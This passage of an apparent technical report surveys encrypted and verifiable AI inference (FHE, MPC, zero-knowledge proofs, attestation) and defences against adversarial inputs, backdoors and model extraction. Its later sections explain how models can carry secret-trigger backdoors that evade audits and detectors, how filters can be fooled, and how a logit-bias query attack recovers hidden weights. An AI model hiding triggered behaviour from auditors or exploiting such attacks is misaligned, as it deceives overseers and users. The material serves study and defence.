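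Ordinary GPUs have weakened the case for special chips. Jayashankar and colleagues found that eight B200s roughly matched one proposed FHE chip, CraterLake, and took 4.4 times as long as the fastest design they considered. The figures for the special chips came from simulations, so real versions might perform worse. Energy may be a better argument for special chips, since Heracles draws 176 watts and a single B200 can draw about 1,000.

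### How long an encrypted prompt takes

The times below are for Llama-3-8B to process a prompt with 128 private tokens, or roughly 100 words.

| Source | GPU | One GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | H100 | 366 s | Not tested |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | H100 | 370 s | 62 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | B200 | 241 s | 43 s |
| You and colleagues | H100 | 94.5 s | 25.3 s |
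| You and colleagues | RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s | 21.6 s |
| Jayashankar and colleagues, no encryption | H100 | 0.03 s | Not tested |

The fastest results in the table come from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which automatically divides encrypted computations among GPUs. The paper also cites a time of 20 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards for Sylph, a system whose code is not public. TurboFHE's lead probably comes mostly from Sylph's mathematical method, which You and colleagues reimplemented from the Sylph paper, rather than from better scheduling. When they ran Cerium's method instead, TurboFHE was no faster than Cerium on one H100 and only 1.1 times faster on eight.

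On one H100, the best encrypted time is about 3,000 times the unencrypted one. In the earlier H100 tests, a TEE reduced output by 15–17%, which would raise the unencrypted time from 0.03 seconds to less than 0.04. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, the prompt costs about 8 cents under FHE and 0.003 cents in a TEE. The real gap is probably wider, because ordinary servers save money by processing many customers' prompts together. Jayashankar and colleagues have not yet developed an equivalent for encrypted requests.

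These times cover only the prompt and the first token of the answer. If every token took 21.6 seconds, an answer of 200 tokens would take 72 minutes. Later tokens involve less arithmetic, but computing them leaves much of each ciphertext's capacity unused. *Cachemir*'s total times for generating text are estimates built from measurements of separate parts.

Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSETTA* that nonlinear steps such as softmax took more than 70% of *Cachemir*'s text-generation time. They moved the division in softmax to another scheme, TFHE, which handles one number at a time and can look up a function's value in a table while it refreshes the ciphertext. This cut the time for a softmax over 1,024 tokens from 44.1 to 22.2 seconds. Text generation became 1.5 to 2.1 times faster overall, but it is still far too slow for a conversation.

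### Splitting secrets between servers

Many forms of secure multiparty computation (MPC) work by splitting each number into shares. Suppose two companies each run a server, and a customer wants them to compute with the numbers 7 and 5, using arithmetic modulo 100.

1. The customer splits 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. The customer also splits 5 into 30 and 75.
2. The first server receives 62 and 30, and the second receives 45 and 75. Each share looks like a random number.
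3. To add the secrets, each server adds its own shares. The results are 92 and 20, which the customer combines to get 12.

Multiplication requires the servers to communicate, because the product includes terms such as 62 × 75 that neither can calculate alone. One common method uses random numbers prepared in advance, for example 40, 9 and their product, which is 60 modulo 100. The servers hold these only as shares too. They work together to reveal 7 − 40 and 5 − 9, which are 67 and 96 modulo 100. These numbers don't give away the secrets, because neither server knows 40 or 9. The servers then use their shares to calculate:

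60 + (67 × 9) + (96 × 40) + (67 × 96) = 35 modulo 100

The servers can handle many independent multiplications in one exchange, but the layers of a model must run in order. If a model needed 1,000 exchanges and each took 20 milliseconds, the servers would spend 20 seconds waiting for the network. Jayashankar et al. cite BOLT, a system that combines MPC with homomorphic encryption. It took 91 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-Base, a small language model, even on a fast local network. Under FHE, You et al. processed an input for the same model in 4.9 seconds on eight H100s.

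*PUMA* (2023) is still the usual reference for running models with billions of parameters under MPC, at about five minutes per token. More recent measurements at this scale are scarce.

MPC also fails if the two companies pool their shares, or if one hacker breaks into both. Choosing companies in different countries would make collusion harder but also lengthen the delay between their servers. The customer can instead act as one of the two parties, but then the customer's computer has to take part throughout.

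### Prompts and weights

The encrypted language models described here protect prompts much better than weights. Fan and colleagues keep the weights unencrypted on the server and explicitly exclude them from protection. FHE stops the customer from seeing the weights, but so does any ordinary online service. A thief who breaks into the server can still copy them, so FHE in this form does not prevent weight theft, the main threat in OpenAI's and RAND's agendas.

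| Method | Hides prompts from the server's operator | Hides weights from the server's operator | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Yes | Yes, if the weights' owner keeps control of the keys | Physical attacks, side channels or stolen attestation keys |
| FHE, as tested | Yes | No | Theft of the customer's key |
| MPC | Yes | Yes, if the owner splits the weights too | Collusion between the servers |

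A laboratory could also encrypt its weights under FHE, but every multiplication by a weight would then involve two ciphertexts and take more computation. The laboratory and the customer would also have to agree on who holds the decryption key. If the customer held it, a dishonest cloud company could pass the encrypted weights to the customer to decrypt. If the laboratory held it, the laboratory could read the customer's prompts. Splitting the key between them would address both problems, but both would have to take part in decrypting every answer.

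FHE also leaves the length of the prompt and the number of tokens in the answer visible to the server. Checking which model the server ran requires a separate proof, which the next section covers.

### What is practical now

Encrypted lookups and small models are already fast enough for some uses. Jayashankar and colleagues classified a small encrypted image in 0.46 seconds on one B200 GPU, with the same accuracy as without encryption. A single matrix multiplication can also be practical if a company needs only a simple score from encrypted data. In Fan and colleagues' system, one of Llama's smaller matrix multiplications took 0.24 seconds, while a complete layer took 11 seconds.

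Jayashankar and colleagues suggest using FHE for work that can wait, such as predicting a patient's genetic risks or searching a law firm's documents. The medical example is convincing because a hospital may need only one prediction per patient. They argue that the delay is also acceptable for legal discovery because discovery typically takes weeks, but this depends on the number of documents. On one H100, You and colleagues needed 15 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-Base. At that rate, a server with eight H100s could search 10,000 pages of 512 tokens each in about 21 hours, but a million pages would take almost three months.

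Some customers could save time by encrypting only part of a prompt. Fan and colleagues cite a system that processed 4,096 tokens with Llama-2-7B in 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090 cards, but only the last 128 tokens were private. This would suit a question about a published law, where only the client's details are secret, but not a request to summarise a confidential report.

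## Proving what a model computed and DARPA's SIEVE programme

Encryption can hide a customer's prompt from the server, but it does not show which model the server ran. Suppose a customer pays for answers from a model with 400 billion parameters, and the provider runs one with 8 billion instead. The smaller model costs far less to run, and the customer might never notice the difference on easy questions. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes the providers a customer has to worry about as malicious, lazy or buggy. The customer could check by repeating the whole computation, but few customers own the hardware, and the provider may refuse to share the weights.

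### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. ARPA Network, a vendor in the field, credits Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds with a 1979 method for checking such a product cheaply. The provider claims that C = A × B. The checker picks a random list of numbers, *r*, and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If the checker picks the vector r = (1, 3), B × r is (23, 31), and multiplying that by A gives (85, 193). C × r is (85, 196), so the checker rejects C. If the checker had picked (1, 0), the zero would have cancelled the second column of C, and the checker would have missed the error.

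Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. Checking the product takes about 50 million, because the check multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers three times.

If an entry of C is wrong, then whatever the other random numbers are, at most one value of the random number multiplying that entry can hide the error. When the checker draws each number from a million possibilities, a wrong answer passes at most one time in a million. If the checker draws only from 0 and 1, a wrong answer can pass up to half the time, and the checker needs 20 repetitions for similar assurance. The provider must send C before it learns *r*. Both sides must also use whole numbers, because rounding could make an honestly computed answer fail the check.

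In 2019 Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh built this check into Slalom, a system that combines a slow but trusted enclave on a CPU with a fast, untrusted GPU. The enclave sends the matrix multiplications to the GPU, checks the results and does the other steps itself. To hide the customer's data *x*, the enclave adds a random mask *m*. The GPU returns *W* × (*x* + *m*), where *W* is the matrix of weights, and the enclave subtracts *W* × *m*, which it computed beforehand, to get *W* × *x*. The GPU's operator still sees the weights.

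When a model writes text for one user, it multiplies each weight matrix by a single list of numbers, so the basic check saves no computation. An enclave can combine its random numbers with the weights once, in advance, and keep the result secret. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each later check takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of 17 million.

### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

Freivalds' check works only for someone who has the weights, and Slalom's users have to trust the enclave. A zero-knowledge proof removes both requirements, because the provider can prove that it computed the answer with the weights it committed to, without revealing them.

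Many such proofs use the sumcheck protocol, which also replaces a long calculation with a test at random points. Suppose the provider has committed to a table with rows (3, 5) and (2, 7), and claims that the entries add up to 17.

1. The provider sends the row totals, 8 and 9, and the checker confirms that they add up to 17.
2. The checker picks a random number, say 10. A straight line that starts at 8 and rises by 1 each step reaches 18 after 10 steps, so 18 is the new total to prove.
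3. The provider merges the two rows in the same way. The first column, 3 and 2, becomes −7, and the second, 5 and 7, becomes 25. The checker confirms that they add up to 18.
4. The checker picks another number, say 4, and merges −7 and 25 into 121. The provider then proves that the committed table, merged using 10 and 4, really gives 121.

A provider who falsely claimed a total of 18 might send 8 and 10 as the row totals. The line would reach 28, but the correctly merged entries would add up to 18, so the provider would have to lie again. The last number would almost certainly contradict the commitment. Each round halves the table, so a table with a trillion entries takes 40 rounds.

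Proofs of matrix products use curves instead of straight lines. A zero-knowledge version masks the totals that this example reveals. The provider can produce a proof that anyone can check later by replacing the checker's random numbers with hashes of its own earlier messages.

Sumcheck cannot directly handle softmax and similar steps. For these steps, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses public tables of inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that each pair of values it used appears in the right table. Softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, while most of the large matrix multiplications together took 4 to 6 seconds. The provider also proves its calculation on a copy of the model rounded to whole numbers, which may not behave exactly like the version it normally serves.

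A proof that hides the weights may reveal other details of the model. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that existing proofs for a common type of image model disclose its whole architecture, including the number and order of its layers. The term "zero-knowledge" can also mislead buyers. Allen and colleagues note that blockchain developers often apply it to any short proof, whether or not the proof keeps anything secret.

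### What SIEVE paid for

In July 2019, eight months before DPRIVE, DARPA launched its programme on zero-knowledge proofs with a call for proposals titled *Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation (SIEVE)*. The main use of these proofs was then in cryptocurrencies, which required tiny proofs that anyone could check quickly, even though the work of producing one grew faster than the size of the computation. DARPA wanted proofs about computations with billions of elementary operations, or gates, so it asked for methods in which this work grows only in proportion to the computation. In return, it would accept longer proofs and a live exchange between the prover and the verifier. DARPA thought even a proof that took a day to produce on powerful computers might suit some military uses.

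Most of the intended uses concerned cyber operations, such as proving that a program has an exploitable flaw without revealing the flaw. The call also gave a machine learning example, proving without showing the data that a developer built a classifier from permitted data. It excluded methods that rely on secure hardware such as Intel SGX.

The programme had three phases over four years, with time limits of 10, 1 and 0.1 microseconds per gate. A model with 7 billion parameters does roughly 7 billion multiplications per token. If each counted as one gate, a proof that met the final limit would take about 12 minutes per token.

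Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks Stealth Software to help advance trusted computing and cryptography* (2020) reports contracts of $12.6 million for Galois and $8.5 million for Stealth Software. HigherGov, which tracks federal contracts, puts the maximum value of the Galois contract at $15.9 million. SRI and the security company Trail of Bits also took part in SIEVE.

A year into the programme, DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) reported that Trail of Bits had proved it could open a smart lock without revealing how. Proofs of this kind took 23 to 256 seconds to check on a desktop computer. Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* describes improvements of "orders of magnitude" by the end of the programme, but the company's published benchmarks, including those in its *SIEVE*, show gains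 of about one order of magnitude.

| Flawed program | Early time | Time in March 2024 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 17 minutes (October 2020) | 1 minute 33 seconds | 11 times |
| FFmpeg | 1 hour 47 minutes (April 2021) | 10 minutes 29 seconds | 10 times |
| OpenSSL | 2 days 23 hours (April 2022) | 7 hours 45 minutes | 9 times |

The early figures for FFmpeg and OpenSSL date from well after the programme began, so they may leave out some progress. To improve reliability, SRI wrote proof software that a computer had checked for mathematical errors. SRI made it 3,000 times faster than earlier checked versions, and as fast as ordinary, unchecked software.

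It is less clear how much of this reached machine learning. Galois highlights three uses, none of which involves AI: proving that software flaws exist, verifying secret hardware designs, and letting Estonian drivers claim an electric-car subsidy without disclosing where they had been.

*zkCNN*, by Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021), is a better candidate. They proved the output of VGG16, an image model that they list at 15 million parameters, in 88.3 seconds, which they say was 1,264 times faster than existing methods. For the main operation, the work needed for the proof grew more slowly than the work needed for the computation itself, which went beyond what DARPA had asked for. SIEVE may have supported the research. Stealth Software's contract included work in College Station, Texas, and Liu listed an address at Texas A&M University in the same town, though this is weak evidence of a connection.

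### How long a proof takes for a language model

zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, brought these methods to large language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test of zkLLM on Llama-2-7B. *DiFR* (2025), which is about checking AI providers' work, gives zkLLM's time for the 13-billion-parameter version and the time for a more general proof system by Chen and colleagues.

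| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN (2021) | VGG16 | 88 s | 341 kB | 0.06 s |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | 803 s | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Llama-2-7B | 2,646 s per token | – | – |
| zkLLMPoT (2026), main operations | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s | 17–20 MiB | 0.4 s |
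| zkLLMPoT (2026), main operations | 13 billion parameters | 131 s | – | Under 0.5 s |

The newest figures are the most impressive but also the least certain, because Liang and colleagues timed each type of operation separately on synthetic numbers and added up the results, partly by interpolation, so a complete proof could take longer. zkLLM's 803 seconds covers a whole pass through the model, and the two tests may have used texts of different lengths, so the sixfold difference is not a measure of progress.

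An A100 GPU, the type Liang and colleagues used, would probably need about a tenth of a second to process the same 512 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model, so even the 131-second proof takes more than 1,000 times as long as the computation it verifies. The provider must also commit to the weights, which takes about two minutes per billion parameters, or half an hour for 13 billion. This is tolerable because the provider does it only once per model.

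*DiFR* cites an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from Llama-2-13B would need 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving under zkLLM. Both figures seem too high. The estimate counts the commitment 2,000 times, although the weights don't change. It also assumes a separate proof for every token, but once the answer is finished, the provider can run the whole text through the model in one pass and prove that pass. This proof would take longer than one for a single token, but probably nowhere near 2,000 times as long. Proofs are still too slow for every chatbot reply, but they could suit occasional audits.

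The provider can shorten the wait by using more machines. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a separate proof for each layer, with hashes linking the output of one layer to the input of the next. The machines can then prove all the layers at once, so the wait depends on the slowest layer. This doesn't reduce the total work. Each layer's proof data is about 7 kilobytes in models with layers up to 768 numbers wide, much narrower than those of today's leading models.

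*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method that gives weaker assurance. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals only those along one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, committing took the provider 5.8 milliseconds and checking the revealed values took the customer 12 milliseconds. The check should catch a provider who swaps the whole model, because almost all the values would be wrong, but it could miss a change to a few neurons. The 3.4 megabytes of evidence also include some of the model's weights, so a laboratory with a secret model would have to limit how many checks it allowed.

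### Proofs of training

A developer might also want to prove how it trained a model, for example to show that it used only licensed data. This takes much more computation than proving that a model produced a particular answer, because training repeats a larger calculation thousands of times. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that took 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

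The browser company Brave describes Confidential-DPproof, which certifies that training followed a rule limiting how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. According to Liang and colleagues, Confidential-DPproof took about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 parameters, and the auditor had to stay online throughout.

Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by not proving the training at all, although they call their system a proof of training. They prove how well the finished model performs:

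1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts medical text, and what result would be acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model and proves the score.

The developer cannot tune the committed model to the test texts, because it sees them only after step 2. But it could tune the next version to them, so the auditor needs new texts each time. Liang and colleagues cite a case in which extra training on biomedical text reduced a model's prediction error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised its error on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested only biomedical text would miss the increase. The proof also reveals nothing about which data the developer used, so it can't replace a proof of training in a copyright dispute.

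### Recomputing a sample

An auditor with access to the weights can rerun some of the prompts. Models usually pick each token partly by chance, but the provider can disclose the random numbers it used. Rounding is harder to deal with because the result can depend on the order of additions. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs also round, and different chips or batch sizes can change the order.

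These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. The auditor therefore feeds the provider's text back through the model and checks whether each token was a plausible choice, within some tolerance. Honest providers fail if the tolerance is too strict, but if it is too loose, a provider can pass the check while saving money with a slightly compressed model.

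An auditor who recomputes a random 1% of answers adds only about 1% to the total computing. If each check reliably detects a wrong model, a provider that uses the wrong model for all of 1,000 answers has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of escaping detection, but one that does so for only 10 of them escapes about 90% of the time. Recomputation suits openly available models best, because anyone can act as auditor. The owner of a secret model would have to trust the auditor with the weights or let the auditor work inside an enclave.

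### Proof-of-Guardrail and attested audits

Attestation from a TEE is the other low-overhead alternative. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show that a particular safety filter, or guardrail, ran before an AI agent answered. Six of the seven researchers work at the company Sahara AI.

A public program containing the guardrail starts inside an enclave on Amazon's cloud, and the developer then loads a private agent into it. For each answer, the enclave signs the program's digest together with a hash of the prompt and the answer. The user can check the signature without seeing the agent's instructions.

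Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Answers took 34% longer on average, though the attestation itself added only about a tenth of a second. The server cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one. The system caught all 210 simulated attempts to alter the guardrail, the attestation or the answer, but these were simple forms of tampering. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could still forge the evidence.

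Jin and colleagues stress that their method does not prove safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. The guardrail also has to be public, so a dishonest developer can practise evading it in private.

The test also does not solve the problem of model substitution. The agent's main model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard both ran on outside companies' servers. The attestation showed that the enclave's program sent requests to those services, but customers had to trust the companies to run the right models.

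In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues proposed attestable audits, which run safety tests inside a TEE so that outsiders can confirm which test was run on which model and that nobody changed the results. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) adapts the idea for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. The enclave signs a record linking the application, the model, the secret scoring rules and the result, so a rejected applicant's auditor can check that the agency applied its declared rules.

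In Bicakci's design, software outside the enclave first converts the application to plain text and looks for hidden instructions to the model. That software could drop a paragraph before the text reaches the enclave. The record includes hashes of both the original file and the converted text, so an auditor with the original can repeat the conversion and compare the results. Bicakci stresses that attestation does not show that an evaluation was fair or scientifically sound.

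### Which claims a proof can support

A correct computation can still produce a dangerous answer. But if the computation is a safety test, a proof of its result is useful evidence about the model.

| Claim | What the evidence can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The customer got the right model | The committed weights produced this answer | Whether those weights are the model the provider advertised |
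| The model has a certain skill | Its score on texts the auditor chose after the commitment | Its performance on other tasks |
| The model treats two groups alike | The difference in its error on two sets of text | Whether this captures the unfairness that matters |
| The model has not memorised a document | How easily it predicts the document | Whether easy prediction means memorisation |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Its score on a set of such requests | Whether different wording would get past it |
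| Training used only permitted data | Each training step used data from a committed collection | Whether the developer had permission for everything in it |
| A guardrail ran | The approved program handled this answer | Whether the guardrail made a mistake |

Proofs of test scores are most useful when a laboratory will not give auditors its weights and the auditors do not trust the laboratory to report its own results. They are less useful against a developer who hides a behaviour, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. An auditor who does not know the phrase would almost certainly not include it in the test.

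A good audit result protects customers only if the provider serves the model the auditor tested. A provider could prove a safety score for one set of weights and then sell access to another. To prevent this, it could run the slow proof once, for the audit, and then have a TEE attest that each server loads weights matching the commitment used in that proof. Customers would then need to trust the hardware for everyday answers, but not for the audit.

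## Defence against adversarial inputs and model extraction

A model running in an enclave answers prompts from anyone with a valid account, so an attacker can sign up and send it adversarial inputs or copy it without breaking the enclave. Better hardware isolation doesn't help, because the defender has to distinguish the attacker's prompts from those of other customers.

DARPA funded research on deceptive inputs and later on testing military systems in the field. IARPA, its counterpart for the US intelligence agencies, funded research on hidden triggers planted in models.

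### Deceptive inputs and GARD

In February 2019 DARPA described a slightly altered stop sign that a person would still recognise, but that a model classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. DARPA had created the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme to find defences against such attacks.

Adversarial inputs work because a model adds up many small effects. Suppose a simple classifier gives each of an image's 10,000 pixels a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight and adds up the results. Random brightness changes of 0.01 mostly cancel out, and typically shift the total by about 0.1. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten the pixels with positive weights by 0.01 and darken the others by the same amount, so that every change shifts the total in the same direction. The total then shifts by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10, a hundred times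 as far, and the picture looks the same to a person. Real models are more complicated, but they respond to very small changes in roughly this way, so the attacker makes one small change to the image, recalculates the effect of each pixel and makes another.

Defences at the time tended to work only against particular attacks, according to DARPA's *GARD*. The GARD programme was meant to produce a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests in realistic scenarios. Intel and Georgia Tech led one team under a four-year, multimillion-dollar contract.

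GARD's clearest results are tools for testing. In December 2021 DARPA described Armory, a platform that runs known attacks against a defence and lets researchers vary the scenario. Armory uses a software library that covers four kinds of attack: evasion (deceptive inputs), poisoning (corrupted training data), extraction (copying the model) and inference (learning about its training data). GARD researchers also released a dataset for testing how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world.

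*DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (DefenseScoop, March 2024) reported that the Pentagon's AI office had received technology from GARD, which was then nearing its end. The developers of *Armory-library*, the successor to Armory, planned to archive Armory in 2024. DARPA's summary of GARD lists the tools but includes no figure for how much harder the programme made models to fool, and no conclusion about whether a broad defence is possible. Researchers who tested published defences in 2025 found that attackers who adapted to a defence usually got past it.

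### A defence with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing is an exception, because its guarantee holds against every attack within a stated limit. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the model picks most often. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the model picks the winning class with probability at least *p*, then:

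Certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its left. For a probability *p* of 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 1.28, so noise of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No change smaller than 0.64 can alter the smoothed answer.

A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so most of the votes stay the same. In the worst case, a change of 0.32 reduces the winning class's share from 90% to 74%. The share can't fall to 50% until the change reaches 0.64.

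The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A sticker that changes 100 values by 0.5 each has size 5, far outside the guarantee. A change of size 0.64 spread evenly over a typical image of about 150,000 values alters each value by less than half the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital picture. The guarantee therefore protects much better against invisible changes than against visible ones such as a sticker on a stop sign.

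The defender also has to estimate *p* by running the model on many noisy copies of the input. If the model gives 1,000 copies the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 1.91, which is about half as large again but takes 100 times as much computation. Stronger noise would also increase the radius, but it would make the copies harder to classify.

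The guarantee is much weaker for language models. Text has no equivalent of slightly brightening a pixel, and an attacker can replace words or add a paragraph. To adapt the method to a filter that labels prompts safe or unsafe, a defender can hide random words in each copy of the prompt instead of adding noise. Suppose each copy keeps any given word with a probability of 10%, and the filter labels 90% of the copies unsafe. If an attacker replaces four words, 66% of the copies contain none of the replacements. The attacker can change the labels of at most the other 34%, so at least 56% of the copies are still labelled unsafe. With five replaced words, that minimum falls to 49%, and a majority is no longer guaranteed.

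The filter must classify each prompt from about a tenth of its words, and injected instructions are often longer than four words. Chatbot replies are even harder to protect because there is no short list of classes to vote on. Smoothing guarantees only that an answer is stable, so if the filter wrongly labels a dangerous prompt safe, the guarantee covers that label too.

### Hidden triggers and TrojAI

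A Trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. Attestation can't find one, because the approved weights already contain it. IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover removing Trojans as well as detecting them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the results.

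TrojAI focused on buyers who receive a model and can't inspect its training. The organisers prepared clean and poisoned models and kept the test set secret. Research teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages, and the organisers ran them and published the scores. The early rounds used image classifiers. The organisers added large language models after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023.

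The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a Trojan become too faint. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that makes the model misbehave in the same way across many unrelated inputs. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, though it needs far more computing. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers, so a detector has to use the model's calculations to guide its search. If the trigger is an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, there may be no fixed phrase to find.

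Detectors raised false alarms on clean models. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. An attacker could exploit the shortcut in much the same way as a trigger.

In the language-model round of April 2024, the detectors' success depended heavily on which Trojans they were tested on. The organisers scored each detector by the chance that it rates a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Four teams scored 1.0, but the official test included only Trojans whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the score fell to about 0.5 in the worst case. Twelve models is a small sample, but a real attacker might accept a trigger that works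 80% of the time if it escapes detection.

In another experiment, the evaluators looked for signs of an active Trojan inside 40 language models. They recorded the internal values at each layer, averaged them separately for inputs that did and did not set off the Trojan, and used the difference between the averages to score new inputs. On the same scale, the best layer scored 0.998 on average if the planted response came straight after the trigger, but 0.865 if it could come anywhere later. The signal was usually clear by the fourth layer. The method needs examples of the trigger, which a defender facing an unknown Trojan doesn't have, so it is more useful for studying where a known Trojan operates.

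Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a Trojan completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. Existing techniques make the trigger work less often, but the defender can't be certain that the model is clean. Detectors overfitted to the models they were trained on, and methods for images often failed on text until the teams reworked them. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining those from a single team.

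IARPA describes large language models as a "security crisis", and lists models above about 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models and AI agents among the gaps in its TrojAI programme. IARPA had an interest in presenting the programme as a success, so these admissions are credible. Because of these gaps, TrojAI's best scores are weak evidence about today's leading models.

### SABER and systems in the field

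DARPA started its next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in response to the lack of tests on equipment in use. It announced the programme on 29 January 2025 (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*). Bastian, the programme manager, met possible bidders on 12 March (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*).

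Researchers had mostly tested attacks in simulations or controlled physical settings, and DARPA's *SABER* describes the risks to battlefield systems as largely unknown. A patch that fools a camera in a laboratory may fail when viewed through dust or from a moving vehicle, but attackers in the field can also combine methods, such as jamming a drone's radio while deceiving its camera. SABER is meant to build a red team that can serve as a model for others, and to have it test ground and air vehicles that the military could deploy within one to three years.

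The Pentagon's AI office had received GARD's technology ten months before the announcement, yet Bastian told DARPA that no well-developed capability existed for testing AI systems already deployed on the battlefield. The tools were apparently not enough without people who could use them on real equipment, which supports HackerOne's advice to the UK about red teams. DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER, and some may stay classified.

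### What a model's scores give away

An attacker can also use a customer's access to copy part of a model. After reading a prompt, a language model produces a list of numbers called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by its final matrix of weights to score every token in its vocabulary.

Scores = final matrix × hidden state

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out that a model's hidden state is much shorter than its vocabulary. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but a hidden width of only 4,096. It calculates the 100,000 token scores by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix with 4,096 columns. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of those columns, and all the lists lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions.

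In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden width of 2, let the final matrix have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 3).

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1 | 4, 1, 11 |
| B | 2, 5 | 2, 5, 19 |
| C | 3, 3 | 3, 3, 15 |

The scores for prompt C are the average of those for A and B. Scores for further prompts would also be mixtures of A's and B's, so the attacker learns that the width is 2. The attacker can also use the lists to recover the final matrix, but not exactly, because different matrices can produce the same scores. Doubling every number in the matrix and halving every hidden state would leave the scores unchanged, and so can mixing the hidden numbers in other ways, with a matching change to the matrix.

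Commercial services usually return scores for only the few most likely tokens, but some have let customers add a bias to chosen tokens. An attacker can add a large bias to an unlikely token so that the service returns its score, then subtract the bias and repeat this for the rest of the vocabulary.

The attack confirmed that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048, at a cost of less than $20 in queries per model. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. A simple fix is to block requests that both set a bias and return scores. Removing scores altogether is safer, but honest customers use them to judge how confident a model is or to choose among fixed answers.

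The final matrix can't answer prompts by itself. In a trillion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden width of 10,000, it would hold 0.1% of the weights. The study is important mainly because it recovered exact weights from services that were meant to return only answers.

### Copying by distillation

A competitor can make a useful copy of a model without its weights through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when rivals do it without permission.

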